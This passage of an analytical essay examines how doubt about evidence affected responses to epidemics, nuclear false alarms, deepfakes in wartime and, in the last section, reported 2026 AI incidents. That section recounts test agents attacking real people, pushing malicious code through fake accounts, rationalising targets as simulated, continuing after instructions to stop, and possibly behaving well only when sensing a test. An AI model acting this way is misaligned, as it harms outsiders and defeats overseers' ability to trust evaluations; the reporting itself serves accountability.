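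The clearest case of suppression involved the genome of SARS-CoV-2. Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai finished sequencing it on January 5, 2020. On January 11 Zhang let an Australian colleague, Edward Holmes, post it online, and the authorities closed the Shanghai laboratory for "rectification" the next day. Once the genome was public, laboratories everywhere could use it to develop tests and check their results against it, without having to trust the Chinese government.

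The missing cases are harder to classify. At first, a patient generally counted as a confirmed case only after a demanding series of checks. An official might set such rules either to avoid a false alarm or to keep the numbers low. The Associated Press obtained internal documents about these weeks but could not establish whether local officials had failed to report cases or national officials had failed to record them.

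Whatever caused the delay, it gave the virus more time to spread. Early cases in Wuhan doubled about every seven and a half days. At that rate, infections would have grown by roughly three-quarters in the six days from January 14 to 20.

Nobody involved seems to have held back because they thought a document or laboratory result might be forged. WHO's committee members had doubts about how severe the disease was and how far it had spread outside China. Wuhan therefore offers little support for the paralysis hypothesis. Synthetic media could still have made things worse by giving the censors a better excuse. The police dismissed Li's message as a rumor, but today they could also claim that someone had made the laboratory report with AI.

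### Trust in governments and in other people

Once officials issue a warning, the public has to act on it. "Lost trust" can mean very different things here. People may distrust their government because they think it is incompetent or dishonest. They may distrust other people and expect their neighbors to ignore a quarantine. Or they may doubt one piece of evidence, such as a hospital video, while trusting both their government and their neighbors. Most research on pandemics measures trust in governments or other people, while the deepfake experiments measure doubt about evidence.

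In the best-known study, published in 2022, Thomas Bollyky and colleagues compared COVID-19 infection rates in 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. Countries that scored well on standard measures of pandemic preparedness did not have meaningfully lower infection rates, but countries with more trust did. The researchers estimated that there might have been about 13 percent fewer infections worldwide if every country had had at least Denmark's level of trust in government, and about 40 percent fewer if every country had had at least Denmark's level of trust in other people.

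Those estimates hold only if trust itself lowered infections, and the study can't show that it did. Danes also have generous sick pay and many jobs that people can do from home. The researchers adjusted for national income and some other differences, but they couldn't adjust for every way that high-trust countries differ from others. They also had to estimate infections with a model, since many people never took a test. Even a real difference between countries would not show that trusting individuals were less likely to get infected than their distrustful neighbors.

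Trust in other people may matter because people are more willing to make a sacrifice if they expect others to make it too. But unlike the neighbors with sandbags, someone who stays home during an epidemic protects herself from infection even if nobody else stays home. If everyone else stays home, she has less reason to, because going out is safer.

Olivier Bargain and Ulugbek Aminjonov measured behavior more directly, using Google's data on people's movements in European regions in early 2020. After lockdowns began in March, people cut nonessential trips more in regions with higher trust in politicians. These regions also differed in other ways, so trust may not explain the whole difference.

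A survey of 1,572 people in Monrovia, Liberia, during the 2014 Ebola epidemic helps distinguish distrust of a government from disbelief in a disease. Robert Blair and colleagues found that people who distrusted the government were less likely to say they took precautions at home or followed its restrictions, but knew as much as other people about Ebola's symptoms and how it spreads. Better evidence about the disease would probably not have changed their behavior much.

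High trust can also make people less careful. Catherine Wong and Olivia Jensen studied Singapore early in the COVID-19 pandemic and described a "paradox of trust". Singaporeans were so confident in their government's ability to handle the virus that many underestimated the risk and saw less need to take precautions themselves. The study covers only one country, and confidence in a competent government may have been partly justified. Still, the finding suggests that the benefits of trust depend on what the government tells people.

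The government in Wuhan reassured the public about the virus. On January 18, 2020, tens of thousands of families attended a community banquet in the city. The mayor later explained that it went ahead because of an earlier judgment that the virus had limited spread between people. A family that stayed home because it distrusted the authorities would have been safer. General distrust makes people slower to accept official warnings, but it also makes them slower to accept false reassurance, an effect that neither hypothesis covers.

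But distrust of officials doesn't reliably protect people from other false claims. In early 2020 hundreds of Iranians died from drinking methanol, many after hearing a rumor that alcohol protected against the coronavirus. In May 2026 a resident of Ituri, the Congolese province where the latest Ebola outbreak began, said some people thought doctors were lying and others believed strong drink made them immune, according to ActionAid UK's *1 in 3 people in Ituri believe Ebola is not real*.

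### Fakes and claims of fakery in 2026

AI-generated doctors are now common, though mostly in videos about everyday health. 김 (2026), in *할머니, 건강 유튜브 봐요?* ("Grandma, do you watch health videos on YouTube?"), reports on the 100 most-viewed videos about elderly people's health posted on YouTube in South Korea that April. Of these, 42 used AI, and 24 of those impersonated doctors or other experts. Real experts appeared in only six of the 100. Maldita.es' *From Doctors to Healers* (2026) found 232 Facebook accounts posting AI-generated health content in English and Spanish, with more than 81 million followers in total. These figures don't show how many viewers took the advice, but they suggest that someone who looks for a doctor's opinion during the next outbreak could easily find a fake one.

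On May 2, 2026, WHO received the first reports of hantavirus on the Dutch cruise ship MV Hondius. Hantaviruses usually spread from rodents. Scientific American's *The hantavirus outbreak is reviving some of the worst COVID conspiracies* (2026) reports that misinformation quickly followed. Some of it exaggerated the outbreak. Alethea, a company that tracks online disinformation, found a TikTok video with an AI-generated map showing dozens of outbreak clusters when there were fewer than ten cases. MEAWW's *Is video of rats jumping from truck to spread Hantavirus real?* describes an AI-generated video of rats as big as a truck's wheels.

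Other people claimed that the real outbreak was fake. After a quarantined passenger posted an emotional video from the ship, social media users called him a "crisis actor". PolitiFact found no credible evidence for this. Posts suggesting that actors had staged the outbreak, with footage of a man smoking among body bags, got more than 220,000 views, according to Black Dot Research's *Do these videos show actors faking the Hantavirus outbreak?* (2026). Euronews (2026) reports that X's chatbot Grok told users that "hanta" meant something like a scam in Hebrew, before correcting itself.

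The outbreak ended by July with 13 people ill and three dead (Turner, 2026, *The hantavirus outbreak is over, WHO declares*). We can't tell whether the fakes or the denials changed anyone's behavior. They probably had little chance to, because health agencies could use the ship's passenger list to identify most of the people at risk and didn't need millions of others to change their habits.

Controlling Ebola requires much more public cooperation, since sick people have to come forward and families have to change how they care for the dying and bury the dead. Kabumba and Adetayo report that when the outbreak in Congo began, many people dismissed the news as a "Western conspiracy". A video in which a woman says there is no Ebola in the country got more than 41,000 likes on X, according to allAfrica's *Ebola Misinformation Stalls DRC Response* (2026). Nothing suggests that the video was made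 with AI, which a denial like hers doesn't require.

Surveys in the affected provinces show that it matters whether people distrust claims about the disease or the teams responding to it. In ActionAid's rapid assessment in Ituri in May, 64 percent of people believed that Ebola was real and had no spiritual or mystical cause. The charity's headline that one in three people think Ebola isn't real overstates this result, because the other 36 percent may include people who believe in the disease but blame it on spirits. Later, as the number of cases approached 10,000, the International Rescue Committee reported a survey in which nearly everyone had heard of Ebola, but 85 percent said that mistrust of the response teams would keep them from seeking care.

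That figure records what people said they would do, and some of them would surely go to a clinic if they became very ill. It also measures trust in the responders rather than belief in the evidence for Ebola, since a person can accept all the facts about the disease and still fear what will happen to her at a treatment center.

Such fears are partly based on experience. In allAfrica's *Ebola Outbreak* (2026), Sriram Shamasunder describes how a crowd burned down an Ebola treatment tent in Mongbwalu and international agencies responded with more education about the disease. He argues that the agencies misread the problem, which had more to do with a long history of exploitation than with ignorance. The previous large outbreak in eastern Congo gave people another reason for suspicion. An independent commission found in 2021 that aid workers, including some employed by WHO, had sexually abused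 women during the response.

Some field evidence suggests that refusing to cooperate helps Ebola spread. allAfrica's *La résistance communautaire complique la riposte contre Ebola en Ituri* (2026) reports that officials in Ituri saw new cases fall in neighborhoods that followed the precautions, while elsewhere some people still denied the disease or refused to work with response teams. This is an observation by officials, however, and the neighborhoods may have differed in other ways. Distrust was only one of the obstacles. Mohammad, Summers and Woods (2026), in *The Ebola crisis is far outpacing the response, Congo's IRC director says*, also blame budget cuts and a lack of data.

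Ebola had reached Kenya and Nigeria by October, according to ECDC's *Importation of Ebola cases to Kenya and Nigeria* (2026). A graphic then circulated in Kenya with an invented quote from the health minister announcing a total lockdown, which the government had consistently ruled out (Kamau, *No, Kenya's Health Minister Did Not Announce an Impending Ebola Lockdown*, 2026). Some of the posts also mentioned confirmed Ebola cases. A reader who dismissed everything in such a post would have been right about the lockdown but wrong to conclude that there was no Ebola in Kenya. The posts Kamau sampled had drawn only hundreds of views and likes, so few people could have believed the false lockdown or dismissed the real cases because of them.

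## Military and political crises

Waiting for better evidence is often the safer choice in a military crisis, because a government that fires missiles in response to a false alarm starts the war it feared. A false alarm about an outbreak does less harm, since a family that takes unnecessary precautions loses only some time and money. But an army that ignores a real attack may lose its aircraft before they take off, and a leader who dismisses a genuine ceasefire offer as a trick can prolong a war.

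The cost-loss rule needs a small change here, because most of the harm from a mistaken launch occurs only if the warning is false. Let F be the harm from acting on a false warning, M the harm from not acting on a true one, and p the chance that the warning is true. Acting is better if p·M is greater than (1 − p)·F, which gives:

p > F / (F + M)

If firing missiles by mistake would be 99 times as bad as holding fire during a real attack, a leader should be more than 99 percent sure of an attack before firing. Starting the engines of parked bombers requires much less certainty, because a needless start wastes some fuel, while failing to start during a real attack could mean losing the whole fleet. If that makes M 99 times as large as F, crews should start the engines once the chance of an attack passes 1 percent.

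### Two kinds of sensor

The United States checks warnings of a missile attack with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, a practice called *dual phenomenology*. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes how this worked during the Cold War. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine soon after launch, and ground radars detected the missile itself several minutes later. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can give off similar heat, but they are unlikely to cause a false radar detection at the same time. A land-based Soviet missile took about 30 minutes to arrive, which left time for the second check, but a missile from a nearby submarine could leave much less.

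One kind of sensor isn't enough to confirm an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, and that each kind of sensor detects 99 percent of attacks but gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If only the satellites report an attack, the chance that it is real is about 0.1 percent. If the radars independently agree, the chance rises to about 50 percent. A false alarm is still about as likely as a real attack, so officers also have to ask whether the reported attack makes military sense.

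American commanders dismissed almost all the alarms they received. According to Hart and Goldwater, they held 78 conferences in 1979 to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America, in addition to 1,544 routine conferences. Only four alarms in 1979 and the first half of 1980 led to the next level of conference, which brought in more senior officers, and none led to the highest level, which would have included the president.

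The second sensor helps only if officers see its report separately. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, describes Chinese interest in merging data from different sensors and using AI to tell real alarms from false ones, and warns that this could undermine the two-sensor check. An officer who sees only the merged result might not know that the sensors gave conflicting readings.

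### The false attacks of 1979 and 1980

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks, showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) reports that NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow got into the live warning display. People often instead blame a technician for loading a training tape by mistake. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure.

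*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of declassified White House papers, explains how officers caught the error. The Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, received data directly from the sensors as well as through NORAD. Within a minute, officers there noticed that the two sets of data didn't match. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. In less than six minutes, the officers concluded that the warning was false.

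Ten fighter planes and the president's flying command post had already taken off by then, though the president was not aboard. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, told President Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown's account is probably more reliable because he wrote it within two weeks of the incident, though he had a reason to be reassuring.

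A similar alarm on June 3, 1980, came from a faulty chip, which put the number 2 into messages that should have shown zero missiles. The Strategic Air Command ordered its bomber crews to start their engines, even though NORAD said it had no sign of an attack. Officers soon decided that the data were wrong because the sensors had detected nothing, and the numbers changed without a logical pattern and differed between command posts. The crews shut down their engines. Later that month, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered commanders not to move forces on computer-generated warnings unless sensor data confirmed them.

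In both cases, doubt was protective because officers could resolve it quickly. They distrusted one display, rather than all their equipment, because more direct evidence contradicted it.

Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack if stray, erroneous data had come first. Staff who were busy tracing a computer fault might have mistaken the first real missiles for more bad data. An enemy could try to cause such confusion deliberately, which makes this a military version of the paralysis hypothesis.

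Precautions can also be more dangerous than they look, because an enemy that sees bombers getting ready may respond with an alert of its own. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter that the 1979 error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Reporters later asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert in this way, and an official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

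### Five missiles in 1983

On September 26, 1983, the Soviet Union's new warning satellites reported one American missile launch, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the alarm was false. According to Physics Today, he did so because he expected a real American attack to involve a barrage of missiles, he didn't trust the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual. Russia Matters reports that a satellite had registered sunlight reflected off cloud tops as missile launches.

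Many accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war, which probably goes too far. The computer sent its alarm up the chain of command automatically, and at least three higher levels would have reviewed it before anyone decided what to do. Soviet forces also planned to retaliate only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory. Petrov's doubt removed one source of danger, but the country had other protections. (He could not be sure of that at the time, and nobody knows what would have happened if he had confirmed the attack.)

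His first argument would have failed against an enemy who fired only a few missiles, as one trying to kill the Soviet leadership by surprise might have done. An officer who always dismissed warnings of small attacks might eventually have missed a real one.

### A true warning that Stalin rejected

In June 1941, Joseph Stalin dismissed accurate warnings that Germany was about to invade the Soviet Union. Germany had gathered about three million soldiers near the border, and Soviet agents in Berlin and Tokyo had warned of an invasion. On June 17, Stalin received a report from a source in German air force headquarters that preparations were complete and an attack could come at any time. He wrote on it that the source was a "disinformer" and added an obscenity. Germany invaded five days later.

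Stalin had some reason to doubt the warnings. Britain, which also warned him, wanted the Soviet Union to join its war against Germany. Several predicted invasion dates had already passed, and the Germans were spreading stories that the troops were there to threaten Britain or to pressure Moscow into concessions. He also feared that mobilizing would provoke the war he wanted to postpone, so he thought F in the rule above was very large.

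Stalin could have had aircraft dispersed and hidden, which would have been far less provocative than mobilizing the army, yet many planes were still standing in the open when Germany invaded in June 1941. The Soviet air force lost about 1,200 aircraft on the first day, most of them on the ground. Moscow sent out an order to prepare for a possible attack, while avoiding any response to "provocations", only a few hours before the invasion, and many units received it too late.

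Before the German invasion of 1941, Stalin rejected good sources but trusted his own reassuring theory that Hitler would not attack before defeating Britain. His failure to foresee the invasion was disastrous, but it doesn't show that he distrusted everything. The historian Barton Whaley argued that German deception made Stalin confident of the wrong answer rather than confused. Someone who had doubted both the spies and the reassuring stories might have taken more precautions.

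Soviet leaders later worried intensely about another surprise attack. National Security Archive (2018) published a speech in which KGB chairman Yuri Andropov made it the agency's "main objective" not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. In November 1983, when NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, Soviet forces put some aircraft on higher alert. The exercise wasn't cover for an attack, but officers ordered not to miss anything will find it hard to accept evidence of restraint.

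American intelligence analysts doubted that the Soviet alarm was real. In a 1984 estimate, they concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war, but in 1990 a presidential advisory board decided that the analysts had been too dismissive. According to Nukewatch's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*, the US Air Force intelligence officer Leonard Perroots recalled that analysts could always explain away a halt in Soviet flights, until photographs showed armed fighters on alert in East Germany. Perroots advised against raising the American alert in response. He underestimated how frightened the Soviets were, and his mistake may have helped keep the peace.

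### The video before Gabon's failed coup

Those decisions all depended on secret information, and the public learned of most of them later or not at all. In Gabon, the public and the soldiers who attempted a coup saw the same video.

President Ali Bongo suffered a stroke in October 2018 and disappeared from public view. The government said little for weeks, and some people thought he was dead. On December 31 it released a video of his New Year's address, in which his face looked stiff and he rarely blinked. Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the "Deepfake" Video* (2019) reports that Bruno Ben Moubamba, a politician who had run against Bongo, called it a deepfake. The forensic specialist Hany Farid thought something looked wrong, and the detection company Deeptrace thought the video was probably not a deepfake, but neither could be certain.

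The video was probably genuine. MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn’t the deepfakes themselves* (2019) reports that later forensic analysis found no sign of alteration. A stroke could also explain his appearance, as one of the government's critics pointed out at the time.

On January 7, 2019, a group of soldiers took over state radio and announced a new government. Their leader said the address had "reinforced doubts" about Bongo's ability to do his job, according to DW's *Gabon foils army coup attempt* (2019). In another part of their statement, quoted in Internet Without Borders' *Gabon*, the soldiers accused people around the president of putting a seriously impaired patient on display. This appears to be a different grievance from the one in many later accounts, which say that suspicion of a deepfake helped to cause the coup attempt. MIT Technology Review says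 that the mere idea of deepfakes sped up the crisis.

The soldiers used the video as evidence that Bongo was too ill to govern, an accusation that makes sense only if the man in it was Bongo. They might have attempted the coup without it. Rumors of a deepfake may have added to the general suspicion, since the Gabonese press was discussing the possibility that month, but nobody has shown that the rumors led the soldiers to act. The government arrested the coup's leader within hours.

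Before the coup, public doubt forced the government to produce some proof that Bongo was alive and well. The video failed as proof mainly because people doubted the government's account of his health. Better evidence that the video was authentic would not have shown whether he could govern.

### The fake Zelensky surrender

Ukraine's government warned the public about a deepfake of President Volodymyr Zelensky before one appeared. On March 2, 2022, a week after Russia's full-scale invasion began, its Center for Strategic Communication said people might soon see a deepfake of him surrendering. CyberScoop's *Zelenskyy deepfake crude, but still might be a harbinger of dangers ahead* reports that soldiers shared similar warnings on Telegram that day.

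Two weeks later, hackers placed a false surrender message in the news ticker of the television channel Ukraine 24. A video also appeared online in which a strangely motionless Zelensky told troops to lay down their weapons. According to a Wired article in the AI Incident Database, Zelensky posted a denial minutes after the channel reported the hack. Meta removed the video from its platforms.

In the fake video, Zelensky's head didn't sit properly on his body and the voice wasn't his. Many Ukrainians made fun of it. John Scott-Railton, a researcher at the Citizen Lab, told Fortune (2022) that the video was unconvincing and that Zelensky could answer it quickly, but he warned against assuming later fakes would be as poorly made. Because an early warning, obvious flaws and a fast denial were all present, we can't tell which mattered most. No one measured how many soldiers believed the video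 or considered obeying it.

The early warning was more specific than the general notices that Ternovski and colleagues tested. It told people that deepfakes were almost impossible to distinguish from real videos, according to IFLScience, but it also described the false message to expect. People could therefore reject a surrender video without becoming suspicious of every video of Zelensky.

If Zelensky had needed to order a ceasefire, soldiers might have dismissed a genuine video for the same reason they dismissed the deepfake of him telling them to surrender. An army can avoid this problem by sending the order through its commanders, whom soldiers know and can question. Civilians deciding whether it is safe to leave a shelter have no chain of command to check with.

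In other cases, people did doubt real material. *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?* (Twomey, Ching and colleagues, 2023) analyzed tweets about deepfakes in the war and found that much of the misinformation consisted of people calling real media deepfakes, and that some people believed world leaders had died and deepfakes had replaced them. Tweets can't show how common these beliefs were, but a very similar rumor spread about Israel's prime minister four years later.

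### False victories in India and Pakistan

In May 2025, India and Pakistan exchanged missile and drone strikes for four days after a deadly attack on tourists in Indian-controlled Kashmir. Beaty reports that fabricated strike footage, AI-made satellite images and a fake audio clip of a Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert circulated during the standoff. News organizations documented much of the false footage. Agence France-Presse found that the chatbot Grok had misidentified old video from a Sudanese airport as a strike on a Pakistani air base.

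The audio clip is harder to assess because Beaty mentions it in one sentence of an opinion article and doesn't say who made it, how many people heard it or whether any official took it seriously. But its content was plausible. On May 10, Pakistan's military said that the prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons, and the defense minister then said that no meeting was scheduled. When official statements conflict like this, listeners have little to check a fake against.

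Public belief seems to have been more dangerous here than public doubt. Several Indian television channels falsely reported that the navy had attacked Karachi, Pakistan's largest port. Viewers who think their country is winning may see a ceasefire as a betrayal, and a government that fears their anger may keep fighting. Pakistani viewers who believed the report might have demanded retaliation.

Yet the two governments agreed to stop fighting on May 10. Senior officers on each side spoke by phone through an established channel that didn't depend on online information, and other countries pressed both governments to stop. False beliefs may have made the decision harder, but they didn't prevent it. We can't tell whether public pressure led leaders to order any particular strike.

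### Proving that Netanyahu was alive

In March 2026, during the war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, rumors spread that Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu was dead. Tuquero (2026), in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, reports that the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms between March 9 and 17. Some of these posts were probably denials or jokes, so the number measures attention better than belief.

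People commonly mistook fake footage for real and real footage for fake. An apparently AI-generated video showed Netanyahu injured on a pile of rubble. After he gave a genuine press conference by video link, people wrongly claimed that he had six fingers on one hand and that the footage was therefore AI-generated. The Indian fact-checking site BOOM reports that Grok told users the extra finger was clearly visible, even though fact-checkers had already debunked the claim.

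On March 15 Netanyahu posted a video of himself at a café near Jerusalem, joking about rumors that he was dead. Lubell and Elwelly (2026), in *Netanyahu posts video in response to Iran rumours that he is dead*, describe how Reuters verified it. Journalists matched the interior to older pictures of the café and confirmed the date from photos and videos the café had posted. Even so, some viewers insisted that his coffee should have spilled.

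Automated analysis did not settle the argument. One deepfake detection company found no sign of AI, while two university researchers got mixed results. The café's own pictures were better evidence because they did not come from Netanyahu's office. But comparing pictures in this way is becoming less reliable. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that current image generators can keep a person's appearance consistent across many pictures, which makes a matching set easier to fake.

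Wartime restrictions made independent pictures scarce. Netanyahu had visited several sites during the war, but journalists had little or no access, and his office distributed the videos. People who distrusted his office had few other ways to check. Reporters who saw him in person could have reassured them more than another official video.

On March 17 Netanyahu posted another video, in which the US ambassador, Mike Huckabee, said President Trump had asked him to make sure Netanyahu was okay. The exchange looks partly like a joke for the camera. Whatever Trump knew, he could send an ambassador to check in person, while most people had to rely on the video.

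Because of the rumors, Netanyahu spent time during a war proving that he was alive, and public appearances can be risky for a leader whose enemy has promised to kill him. But there is no evidence that the rumors changed a military decision in Israel, Iran or the United States. Doubt about the footage could have mattered much more if he had needed to order an evacuation by video that week.

### Where private channels fail

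Leaders can usually check a claim in ways the public can't, but a phone call, like a video, can be fake. After the November 2008 attacks in Mumbai, Pakistan's president took a threatening call from a man who said he was India's foreign minister, and Pakistan put its air force on high alert. India denied that the minister had made the call, and American diplomats helped clear up the confusion by contacting him directly. The caller didn't use AI, and voice cloning now makes this kind of impersonation easier.

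Calling back on a known number would expose many hoaxes of this kind, but it does much less to reveal what another government intends. In the months before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American and British officials warned that a full-scale invasion was coming. French and German officials were more doubtful, partly because the United States and Britain had been wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2003. France's top general later said that French intelligence had expected the huge cost of conquering Ukraine to deter Russia.

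Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, few doubters thought the evidence of a military buildup was fake. News outlets showed commercial satellite photos of Russian troops near the border, so the public could see much of what leaders could. Stalin likewise knew in 1941 that German soldiers were at his border. In both cases the dispute was about what the troops were there to do, and an authenticated photograph would not have settled it.

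## Warnings about AI systems

A satellite photograph could at least show that Russian troops were near the Ukrainian border, but when an AI system does something dangerous, there is often nothing to photograph. The evidence is usually a log of the commands it ran and a transcript of the text it read and wrote, sometimes including its written reasoning, or *chain of thought*. These records are easy to forge because they are plain text, so a forger doesn't have to fake a face, a voice or shadows. A language model could take only seconds to write a convincing transcript of another model plotting against its users.

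The developer usually holds the full record of what an AI system did. Someone who sees only a published excerpt can't tell what instructions the system had, or whether somebody picked the one alarming run out of a thousand. Provenance records could show that nobody had altered the excerpt, but not that it was typical. In a disease outbreak, a second laboratory can test another patient. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is to run the same model in the same situation again, which outsiders can rarely do. Developers also have good reasons not to publish everything, since a transcript may contain private information or a working attack.

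Most people who could explain the record of an AI incident have an interest in how others read it. A developer may want the incident seen as a testing mistake, a rival as carelessness, and a campaigner as a sign of worse to come. Someone who hears about it can therefore have several doubts, each of which needs different evidence to settle.

| Doubt | What a doubter might say | What would help settle it |
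|---|---|---|
| Whether the event happened | "Somebody made up that transcript." | Records held by someone other than the developer, such as the target of an attack |
| What the event means | "The test was badly designed." | The full transcript, and repeated runs under changed conditions |
| Whether the messenger is sincere | "They're advertising how powerful their model is." | What the messenger risked or gave up by speaking |

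### The July 2026 test

On July 28, 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents assigned a hacking challenge on a simulated network had started to act against real people on the internet. AISI had run the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, it found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

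In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, though it thought the margin between failure and success had been narrow in several cases.

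This is a rare case in which the evidence that doubt protected people comes from what they did rather than from their survey answers. The doubt was also selective, at least for the person who examined the code instead of dismissing it unread.

There is little reason to doubt that the attack happened. The maintainer saw part of it, and GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its rules. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs in which Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope. Adding the one run involving GPT-5.6 Sol gives the institute's total of ten. Outsiders can check less now than they could in July because the institute and GitHub removed what the agents had left behind.

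The institute also admitted facts that made it look bad. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a setup error made the challenge look impossible to solve by permitted means. These admissions make the institute's account more believable. They also make it harder to say what the incident shows about Mythos 5, because a model that attacks strangers under these conditions might not do so in ordinary use.

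### Whether the model treated its targets as real

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If it had good reason to think so, the incident would look more like a misunderstanding. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) tested this for the institute by rerunning the incident with simulated responses, so that nothing the model did could reach the internet.

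The researchers stopped the original transcript just before the model submitted the malicious code. Because the task was long, the model relied on a summary of the work so far, and the researchers added evidence to that summary that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it kept attacking in every run they observed, even after 16 edits. It still attacked in 3 of 25 runs when the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack.

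Many of the model's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated were bad. For example, it treated a file written for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although a human using such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 types of clearly invalid reasons, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning" and think it probably comes from training that rewards finishing tasks.

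Mythos 5 justified continuing its attack by claiming that its targets were simulated. In a person, we would call this myside bias. Wrongly dismissing the evidence didn't lead to inaction, just as it didn't for the Pennsylvania police officer who mistook a real video for a deepfake.

The researchers admit that they relied heavily on the models' written reasoning and answers, which they could not verify. So even investigators with the complete record can't be certain why a model did something.

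It is also unclear whether newer models are safer. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3 percent. But the newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct, and may have behaved well for that reason. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the training. Anthropic has an obvious interest in crediting it, though that explanation could still be right.

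The two organizations published separate analyses that aren't fully independent. Both organizations used the same transcripts and discussed their findings with each other, and only a few researchers at each saw the unredacted versions. The institute is also giving the transcripts to METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, for its own review.

### When only the developer has the record

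The institute held the first record of the July test, which made the incident easier to confirm than most. Anthropic's incidents were harder for outsiders to check. On July 30, 2026, the company disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems in three incidents during security tests. The company had told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup error had given it to them. Forkast reports that in one case Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and that Anthropic called the event closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

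Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company initially missed a fourth incident. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but overlooked a set in which the model had also had internet access. Staff found this set in August while gathering material for METR. One of the transcripts contained the incident, which had happened in January and gone unnoticed for about seven months.

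The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with possible signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. That is reassuring if the search worked, but outsiders have to trust a company that used its own model to check its own models. Preparing for an outside review did expose a gap that the company's first search had missed, which is a good sign.

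### How the press and politicians read it

News coverage mostly accepted that the July attack had happened but differed over what it meant. Moon's (2026) Engadget story was headlined *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) instead put the responsibility on the institute, writing that it had "accidentally attacked other companies".

The headline of Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) added that the model went on "even when tests flagged the risk to real people". The institute found this in simulated reruns three months after the attack, but a reader could easily think the model had ignored alarms during the attack itself. Someone who discovered the mistake might then doubt the whole incident, even though the attack and the reruns both happened.

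Anthropic's emphasis changed. In August, it told Axios that the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to test AI agents safely (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). In its October assessment, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), the company called the model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". The October statement is more credible as a description of the model because it damages Anthropic more.

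Some politicians took the warning seriously. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said on August 6 that the findings made it more urgent to pass his bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act before the end of the year, according to Forkast. The people running the tests acted much faster. The institute stopped all its related evaluations within an hour of declaring an incident, and Anthropic had already paused its own cybersecurity tests on July 23. Neither had to persuade the public first, and stopping a test is much less disruptive than withdrawing a product that millions of people use.

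### The charge that warnings are marketing

People doubted the sincerity of AI companies' warnings long before this incident. In 2019, OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of its text generator GPT-2 because it feared misuse, and some researchers accused it of seeking publicity. In 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate to license powerful models, and critics said licenses would protect OpenAI from smaller rivals. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* links to a piece that includes the question "Real worry or marketing?" about Anthropic's July disclosure.

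The charge seems reasonable. A company that calls its model dangerous also tells investors that the model is powerful. Complicated rules are harder on a firm with ten employees than on one with thousands, so a large company can gain from regulation it appears to accept reluctantly.

A company can profit from a warning and still be right about the danger. The claim that warnings are marketing also fits some warnings better than others. A company might like people to think that its model is very good at hacking, but it is less likely to want customers to know that the model deceived a stranger while doing routine work. Whether regulation would favor large companies over small rivals depends on the rules. New York's law on advanced AI applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a small rival doesn't have to comply.

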